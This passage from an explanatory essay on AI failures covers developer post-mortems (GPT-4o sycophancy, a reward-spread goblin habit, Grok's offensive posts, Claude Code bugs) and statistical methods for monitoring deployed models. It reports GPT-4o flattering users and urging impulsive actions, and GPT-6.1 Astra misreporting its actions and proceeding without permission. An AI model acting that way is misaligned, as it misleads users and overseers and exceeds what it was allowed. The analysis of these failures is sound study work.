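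The analogy only partly supports unplanned use of AI. A drug prescribed off-label has already passed safety trials for at least one use, and its composition stays the same, whereas a developer can change a chatbot at any time. The doctor who prescribes it has medical training and is accountable for the decision. A doctor who consults a general chatbot is in a similar position, but a patient who follows its advice without a doctor is closer to someone taking medicine without a prescription. The strongest part of the analogy may be that doctors collected and published further cases after the accidental discovery. Chatbot users have no comparable routine for reporting how the advice turned out.

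### What failure records leave out

OpenAI chose its stories because they ended well, and incident repositories collect cases that went wrong, so neither source shows how often a system helps or harms the people who use it.

A widely used product can cause more incidents than a riskier one with fewer users. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 million people a day and seriously harms one in a million of them, or 40 people a day. A specialist tool that seriously harmed one in 100 of its 1,000 daily users would harm only 10 people a day, although each user's risk would be 10,000 times as high. Journalists would probably find more victims of the chatbot.

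Journalists also can't report failures that nobody notices. A person whose visa is canceled has reason to investigate and contact a lawyer or reporter, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot in private may not realize it was bad.

AI systems in one field can seem to fail more than those in others because they are checked more closely. Raji and colleagues note that AI failures seem most visible in healthcare, partly because the field evaluates its systems rigorously. Hospitals can compare a sepsis model's warnings with patients' records, while few landlords check whether the applicants they rejected would have paid the rent. A count of published failures could therefore make hospital software look more dangerous than tenant screening software even if it were safer.

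Raji and colleagues also concentrated on failures of the technology itself and set aside those caused by the infrastructure or environment around it. That choice suited their argument that many AI products don't work, but it probably excluded cases in which a sound product was used in the wrong setting. The 283 cases show that a type of failure occurs and suggest how it happens, but they can't be used to estimate how much of the harm from AI comes from mismatched use, and they probably understate it.

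## What developers' own accounts of failures show

Failure records describe what went wrong but rarely explain why anyone thought the decision behind it was sensible. Chatbot companies sometimes explain this in a post-mortem, the account a company publishes after investigating a failure. Five post-mortems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and together they describe nine faults.

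Some of the nine were errors of judgment, in which the software worked as its developers intended but produced a bad result. Others were ordinary bugs, in which the software did something nobody had intended. Engineers can fix a bug by repairing the code, but correcting an error of judgment requires someone to change their mind about what the product should do or how to measure it.

### A reward built from users' ratings

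On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem arose in a stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers choose the signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes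 favor agreeable answers, as the raters in the study by Sharma and colleagues did. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one once ratings exceed a third of the total, so several small changes could together cause harm even if each is harmless alone. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial separately. The company calls this explanation an early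 assessment and has not published the actual weights.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test), and the people who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they had little bearing on flattery of sincere users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

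The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same proxy that the new reward used. If approval is a poor guide to what is good for people, a model trained to win approval will still pass a test that measures approval. A hospital has the same problem when it checks a cost-predicting algorithm against patients' costs.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers weighed this unease against good test results and positive signals from users, and decided to release the update. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

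The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and if they doubted most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem. But a delay would probably have done little harm, because the previous version worked well enough for OpenAI to go back to it.

Users complained widely about ChatGPT's flattering answers and mocked them on social media, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model from before the update.

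OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavior problems could now block a release even if user ratings looked good. It also planned early trials for volunteers in some cases. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority. Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in help with a spreadsheet, so mismatched use contributed to the failure.

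### A rewarded style that spread

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to another reward. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". OpenAI had trained models for that option with a reward for playful, nerdy writing, and the reward happened to favor metaphors about creatures.

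The habit first became clear after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to check for it too. Its use had risen by 175%, but this did not look especially alarming, and no failed test pointed to a cause. Both staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

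This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Researchers then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

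The words had also become more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but a behavior learned in one setting can carry over to others. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

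OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

This explanation rests on better evidence than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI examined the suspected reward directly. The fault was also unusually easy to study, because a word search can count how often a model mentions goblins. A reward could spread a habit of agreeing with people slightly too often in the same way, and no word search would reliably find it.

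### Instructions and default settings

Developers can also change a chatbot's behavior without retraining it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that affected the instructions given to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions. xAI blamed three of them, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

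Matching the tone of a thread that already contained hate speech meant producing more of it, though the last two instructions sound sensible for a chatbot on a social network, where people presumably want lively replies. xAI found the harmful lines through ablation, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers changed. In its statement, as Engadget quotes it, xAI doesn't mention any test that the update had passed.

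The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8, and it thanked X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish Grok's new instructions.

A bug brought back the old instructions, but someone at xAI had once written them on purpose. The company had also just made a similar choice openly. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI may be right about which lines did the most damage, but its emphasis on outdated code makes the episode look more accidental than this timeline suggests.

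Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes two milder misjudgments the company made with Claude Code, its programming tool. The first concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results than high effort but was much faster on most tasks. On March 4 the company made medium the default.

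Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, just as many of Amazon's customers kept the default threshold for face recognition. On April 7 Anthropic restored high effort. The tests had detected the loss of quality before the release, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It is hard to tell how many did, because people who kept the medium setting may have been content with it or never noticed it.

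The second misjudgment was an instruction to be brief. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to keep text between steps to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic knew that writing at length made this model better at hard problems, but several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance with the instruction. While investigating users' complaints about Claude Code, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the brevity instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

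### Ordinary bugs

The other four faults were bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three of them in September 2025. They made Claude's answers worse at unpredictable times for several weeks.

The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

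The second bug came from a faulty server setting on August 25. It occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.

The third fault affected how Claude selects its next word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for each candidate and chooses among the likeliest. Since December 2024, engineers had been working around a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable candidate. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the likeliest candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

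Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and tried changes on small groups first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone often moves the score by nearly 2 points.

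At 16%, the score in this example would fall by more than 6 points, and a test on the live servers at that hour would probably have shown the drop. Anthropic ran regular tests, but it committed to running them continuously on live systems only after this episode.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they received described different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's routine change.

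Anthropic fixed or reversed the faulty changes, developed more sensitive tests and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

The fourth bug appeared in Claude Code on March 26, 2026. To save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic had the program delete the model's earlier reasoning from that session. According to Anthropic, the program was supposed to do this once but did it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive.

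The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, but none of these caught a fault that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. An unrelated display change also hid the fault from most of the program's testers. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions from the public. Anthropic has since said that more of its employees will use the exact public version, and that it will gradually release changes that could reduce intelligence.

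### Who noticed, and how soon

| Fault | Type | Time until the fix | First known sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Judgment | About 3 days | Testers' unease before release |
| Grok's offensive posts | Both | 16 hours | Posts on X |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | Bug | 30 days | User reports |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | Bug | 8 days | User reports |
| Likeliest word dropped | Bug | About 10 days | User reports |
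| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Judgment | 34 days | Small loss in tests before release |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Bug | 15 days | User reports |
| Brevity instruction in Claude Code | Judgment | 4 days | Broader tests after complaints about the tool |
| Goblins | Judgment | About 4 months | User complaints and a researcher's remark |

The times run from release to the first fix, except for the goblin figure, which runs from the first clear sign of the problem to the retirement of the Nerdy personality. Full repairs sometimes took longer. OpenAI finished restoring the old version of GPT-4o around April 29, and Anthropic took until mid-September to correct the misrouting on most platforms.

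In most of these cases, people reading the answers noticed something wrong before a routine test did. Users were not always the first to notice, however. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before any customer saw it, and Anthropic's tests had already shown that lower effort gave worse results. The most obvious faults also ended quickly. People can see that a chatbot is praising Hitler without a statistical test, but a fault in one request in 125 looks like bad luck to each person it affects.

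Proxies explain only some of the faults. Developers used thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for good answers, the Nerdy reward for a playful style, and a narrow set of tests for the quality of Claude's programming. A better measure might have prevented the harm in each of those cases. It would not have stopped engineers from introducing the bugs, though it might have revealed them sooner. It also would not have helped with the default effort setting, because Anthropic had the relevant measurement and gave it too little weight.

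Only some of the faults count as bias. The flattery does, because it was consistently skewed toward agreement. The misrouted requests look closer to random error, although they repeatedly affected the same users.

### What the companies chose to publish

These first-hand accounts contain details that no outsider could have obtained, such as the testers' doubts and the reason for removing an old workaround. Some are embarrassing, which makes them more credible. OpenAI, for example, could have blamed its tests without mentioning that it had overruled its own experts.

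Outsiders can check only parts of the accounts. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed records of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing first. This broadly fits the symptoms Anthropic described, though Anthropic did not confirm everything in the analysis. Outsiders cannot easily test Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of high demand. The accounts also contain little information about harm. OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic GPT-4o became or how many people acted on its bad advice.

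Companies also decide which failures to explain, and they have most reason to explain the ones the public already knows about. Anthropic's first account followed weeks of complaints. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the academic Ethan Mollick drew attention to the anti-goblin instruction on April 28, 2026. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. If companies mostly write about faults that users found, their accounts will make it look as if users find most faults, however well the companies' own tests work.

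When developers catch a problem before release, they usually leave no public record of it, but there is at least one exception. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had improved in other ways, but Pearl (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that it was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

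In 2025 OpenAI promised to let deception and other behavioral problems block a release, and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. The decision also shows that testing before release can stop a model that performs well on other measures. But no company publishes a full count of the updates it has held back, so outsiders cannot work out what share of faults such testing catches.

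## What monitoring can detect in principle

Several of the faults that AI companies described reached users before any routine test revealed them. Monitoring, which covers any measurement of a system after release, can help find such faults sooner. Some methods need the correct answer for each case. Others use only the data a system receives and the scores it produces, which makes them cheaper and faster but mathematically limits what they can find.

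### Changed inputs

The simplest monitors compare the data a system receives now with the data its developers tested it on. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same source. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks at a single measurement, such as applicants' income. For every level of income, it compares the share of applicants below that level in the two sets. It raises an alarm if the largest difference is too big to plausibly be due to chance.

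Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants earned less than 3,000 a month when it tested its system, and 70% do now. With 50 applicants in each sample, chance could easily explain the difference, but with 1,000 it almost certainly couldn't. With a million in each sample, even a change of 0.3 percentage points would be statistically significant, though it would hardly affect the lender's decisions.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It found that detection depended heavily on sample size and patients' characteristics, and that a model's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether its inputs had changed. Monitoring images requires tracking many measurements at once. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a tool that combines technical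 details of each scan, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed numerical description of the image into a single measure of change.

A change in a model's inputs may be harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, they need to retrain the model. If a software change has corrupted the data, they need to repair it. The alarm looks the same in every case, and engineers who receive too many alarms about harmless changes may start to ignore them.

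### Samples for experts to check

A more direct method is to have experts judge a sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would then lose their usual check, comparing different readings of the same scan. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. This would reveal missed disease but not false alarms, which radiologists would find when they read the X-rays the AI did not call normal.

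Expert time is expensive, so some methods choose the most informative cases for experts to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Kossen and colleagues, that favors the cases expected to contribute most to the model's error. A sample of difficult cases makes a system look worse than it is unless the monitor corrects for the selection. If experts label one in 10 uncertain cases and one in 100 confident ones, each uncertain case should count 10 times and each confident case 100 times.

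The experts should also judge each case without seeing the system's answer, because any error they accept from it will be counted as correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, suggests comparing an AI tool with the radiologist's final report as a substitute for measuring its accuracy. Suppose the tool is wrong on 10 of 100 scans, and a radiologist who sees its output accepts all the correct readings and six of the wrong ones. The tool then matches the final report on 96 scans and seems 96% accurate, though its true accuracy is 90%. Stronger automation bias would inflate the apparent accuracy further, because the radiologist would accept more of the wrong readings.

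### Repeated tests and false alarms

A team that tests a healthy system once a week at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one is 93%. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is a common example. Suppose a hospital expects 80% of a model's alerts to be correct. The chart subtracts 0.2 from a running total for each correct alert and adds 0.8 for each wrong one, but the total never falls below zero. While 80% of alerts are correct, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If only 60% are correct, the total rises by an average of 0.2 per alert and reaches 20 after about 100 alerts. If the hospital sets the alarm at 20, a model still performing as expected has only about a 5% chance of triggering it within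 500 alerts.

That guarantee covers a fixed period. *WATCH* (2025) describes how sequential testing, which dates back at least to Abraham Wald's work in 1945, led to methods that remain valid whenever someone decides to stop. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one such method, testing by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the system is wrong at most 5% of the time. For instance, each error could multiply the money by 2.9 and each correct answer by 0.9. At an error rate of 5%, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often staff check. At 15%, it typically reaches $20 after 40 to 50 cases.

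*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that harmless changes should not trigger costly interventions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's average error since monitoring began has risen above a benchmark, rather than whether its inputs have changed. After a long period of good performance, this average can hide a recent rise in errors. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 900 cases and 15% for the next 100, its average is only 6%. A CUSUM chart would react sooner because it measures the worst recent stretch.

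These examples assume that someone soon learns whether each prediction was right. A lender that defines default as 90 days of arrears has to wait at least three months.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

In the meantime, developers can estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) start with cases whose answers are known. If the model is right on 850 of 1,000, they find the confidence level that 850 cases exceed, say 0.7. They then count how many new cases exceed 0.7. If 780 of 1,000 do, they estimate an accuracy of 78%. In their experiments on image and language datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

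*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains another method, which gives more weight to past labeled cases that resemble the new ones. If older patients have become twice as common, their past results count twice as much. This works only if patients with the same characteristics still have the same chance of disease.

An example shows why monitoring methods that don't use outcomes need some such assumption. A model flags patients who have both a fever and a cough, giving each a score of 0.8, and gives everyone else 0.05. Two hospitals see identical patients, but in the area around South Hospital, a harmless virus causes most cases of fever and cough.

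| Per 1,000 patients | North Hospital | South Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 160 | 40 |
| Other patients who have the disease | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 80% |

A method that ignores outcomes receives the same symptoms, scores and confidence levels from both hospitals, so it must give both the same estimate. That estimate must be wrong by at least six percentage points at one of them. More patients or a more sophisticated method would not help, because the data from the two hospitals would still be identical.

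Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model, unlabeled data can show its accuracy only if what is known about the shift is enough to determine the new relationship between inputs and outcomes. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift.

The same data can also fit two common assumptions that lead to different estimates of the model's errors. Suppose the share of patients flagged at North Hospital rises from 20% to 35%, which either assumption could explain. If the mix of patients has changed but those with the same symptoms are as likely to be sick as before, 80% of flags are still right and the model misses about 33 sick patients per 1,000. If the disease has become more common but causes the same symptoms, 91% of flags are right and the model misses 80 per 1,000.

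Such estimates can still serve as an early warning, because many real changes affect a model's confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces an estimation tool for medical imaging and says it can inform safe use but can't guarantee it. Checking a few outcomes can also settle a question that no amount of unlabeled data could. In the example, checking ten flagged patients at each hospital would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

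### Outcomes that repeat the original mistake

Monitoring can miss bias if it checks predictions against the wrong outcome. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, which predicts the cost of care instead of patients' need for it, checks its predictions each year against actual costs. The system will appear to work well, even though patients in group B, who get less care for the same illness, still have to be sicker than others to qualify for extra care.

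Monitoring can even make the bias worse. Suppose clinics close and patients in group B get less care than before, so their cost falls from $700 to $500 per unit of need. The monitor raises an alarm because the model now overestimates costs in group B. The developers retrain the model on the new costs, and the alarm stops. But with the cut-off still at $10,000, patients in group B now qualify only at a need of 20, up from about 14.3.

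Dolin and colleagues list substitutes that monitors commonly use when true outcomes are scarce, including billing codes, laboratory results and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that these may be noisy or become less reliable over time. Anyone who monitors with a substitute should sometimes compare it with a more direct measure of the target, as researchers did when they checked a cost-predicting algorithm against patients' chronic conditions.

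### How many cases a subgroup check needs

Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for 5% of patients, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing for changes in the pattern of right and wrong predictions across patients, as well as in the average. But checking many groups increases the chance of a false alarm, as does testing every week.

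Whether a monitor raises an alarm also depends on the criterion it is set to check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that the auditing tool AVOIR confirmed both sides' claims in the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used by US courts. A monitor set to ProPublica's criterion would have raised an alarm, while one set to the developer's would not.

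Small groups also supply few cases. Suppose a system's false positive rate is 2% in one group and 4% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. All 1,140 people must be without the condition, because only they can be false positives. If the smaller group makes up 5% of people without the condition, a random sample of such people must include about 23,000 to contain 1,140 from that group. At five minutes per case, experts would need about 1,900 hours to review the sample.

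The random sample would include far more of the larger group than the test requires. Using the extra cases would reduce the total to about 15,500 if the smaller group has the 4% rate. Sampling 1,140 cases from each group would reduce the total further and take about 190 hours, but the auditor must know who belongs to which group. Detecting a smaller gap, between rates of 2% and 3%, would take more than three times as many cases.

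Ferrara describes a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for a test to detect unfairness of a given size. A monitor that finds no significant gap there has not shown that the system is fair. It should report the smallest gap it could have detected, so readers can judge how much the result means.

### Overrides and complaints

Organizations can also monitor how people respond to a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking how many alerts staff receive, how quickly they respond and how often they override the system. These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A low override rate could mean the advice is good or staff accept it without checking, and a high one could mean the advice is bad or staff distrust it.

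A high override rate at least shows that a system is having little effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programs for unemployed people. Measuring the accuracy of the tool's recommendations would not have revealed that caseworkers were ignoring it.

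Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as they did with several chatbots, but people can only report errors they notice. According to the article on chest X-rays, hospitals report few problems with medical devices, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. A sudden increase in overrides or complaints is more useful for choosing which cases experts should check.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

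When people act on a system's predictions, the outcomes no longer show whether those predictions were right. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond by arranging a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return without an appointment, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. The hospital then records 30 returns, so 30% of the alerts seem correct instead of 60%, and more effective appointments would make the model look even less accurate.

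Retraining on these records can turn the apparent error into a real one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which predicts a patient's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors may prescribe statins to patients with high scores, and some of those patients then avoid the disease. A model retrained on their records would underestimate the risk for similar patients, whose doctors might then not treat them.

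Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model has labeled high risk, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that when people rely too much on a model, its false positive rate can rise if it later learns from cases it made predictions about.

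Statisticians can partly correct for the effect of treatment by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If a high-risk patient had a one in four chance of going home without a follow-up appointment and did so, that patient counts four times, to also represent three similar patients who got an appointment. This fails if doctors treat every high-risk patient, because there are no untreated patients to give more weight to. An accurate model makes that more likely, since doctors have more reason to follow it.

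In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomly assigning treatment removes the need to guess why doctors treated someone, but it helped only sometimes. It gave the monitor more patients with follow-up appointments and fewer without, so the monitor detected changes faster in the first group and more slowly in the second. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has become less accurate.

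### Applicants with no repayment record

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes data from the US lender LendingClub in which 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012 (86%) were rejected. Refused applicants who would have repaid are the lender's false positives, so it can't calculate its false positive rate from its own records. Those records show only the opposite error, loans to people who defaulted.

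*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a lender releases a model, applicants may change their behavior in response, and the lender approves those who score above its threshold. The lender then has only the approved applicants' repayment outcomes for training the next model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can still check fairness by comparing approval rates between groups, because this doesn't require repayment outcomes.

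*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data to measure the size of the problem. A company that made small loans in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans the company approved normally. Testing a model only on normally approved loans misjudged its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks good borrowers above bad ones, by about 0.12.

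Kozodoi and colleagues reduced that error to about 0.01, using the random loans only to check the result. They assigned each refused applicant a random outcome based on an existing estimate of risk, calculated the model's accuracy, repeated this many times, and averaged the results.

The method relies on a reasonable estimate of the refused applicants' risk, which the lender can't check from its own records. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that a German bank's data don't contain the information needed to correct for the missing outcomes. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted loans ended in default. Its records would look the same whether 300 or 3,000 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, much like the records of the two hospitals.

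### Leaving some decisions to chance

The most reliable remedy is to collect the missing outcomes on purpose. For example, a lender can approve some applicants it would normally refuse. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests limiting the cost by controlling how often the lender does this and how far below the usual threshold it goes. It shows that without such loans, a lender can end up with a threshold that is too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

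Random approvals harm some of the people who receive them. If the 1,967 random loans in Spain had gone bad at the usual rate of 39%, about 530 fewer would have done so. The lender lost money on the bad loans, and the borrowers fell into debt they couldn't repay.

Hospitals can use a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the risk score. These patients can still get every treatment, but the model doesn't influence who gets it, so developers can retrain the model on records that its scores haven't affected. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute.

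A randomly chosen hold-out set also makes it possible to test whether the system helps anyone, which measuring accuracy alone can't show. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising program at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a randomized trial. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools about likely dropouts found little or no effect on students.

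The more useful the score is, the harder it is to justify withholding it from some patients. In the readmission example, follow-up appointments prevented 30 returns to hospital among 100 flagged patients. If the hospital held out 10 of the 100, and their doctors arranged no appointments without the score, about three more patients would return. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* considers holdouts more acceptable for conditions that aren't life-threatening and that doctors can often identify without a score, such as tooth decay.

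Chislett and colleagues compare several ways to choose which patients have their scores withheld. A random sample gives the most representative data, but patients don't get to consent. Withholding the score at randomly chosen hospitals treats everyone at a hospital alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers probably differ from other patients, and a model trained on their records could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer.

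Chislett and colleagues still argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, because without them a score can become less accurate for everyone. Their argument is strongest when the score needs frequent updating and a missed case does little harm, but hiding a score known to help is hard to justify when a missed case could be fatal.

### Chatbots and agents
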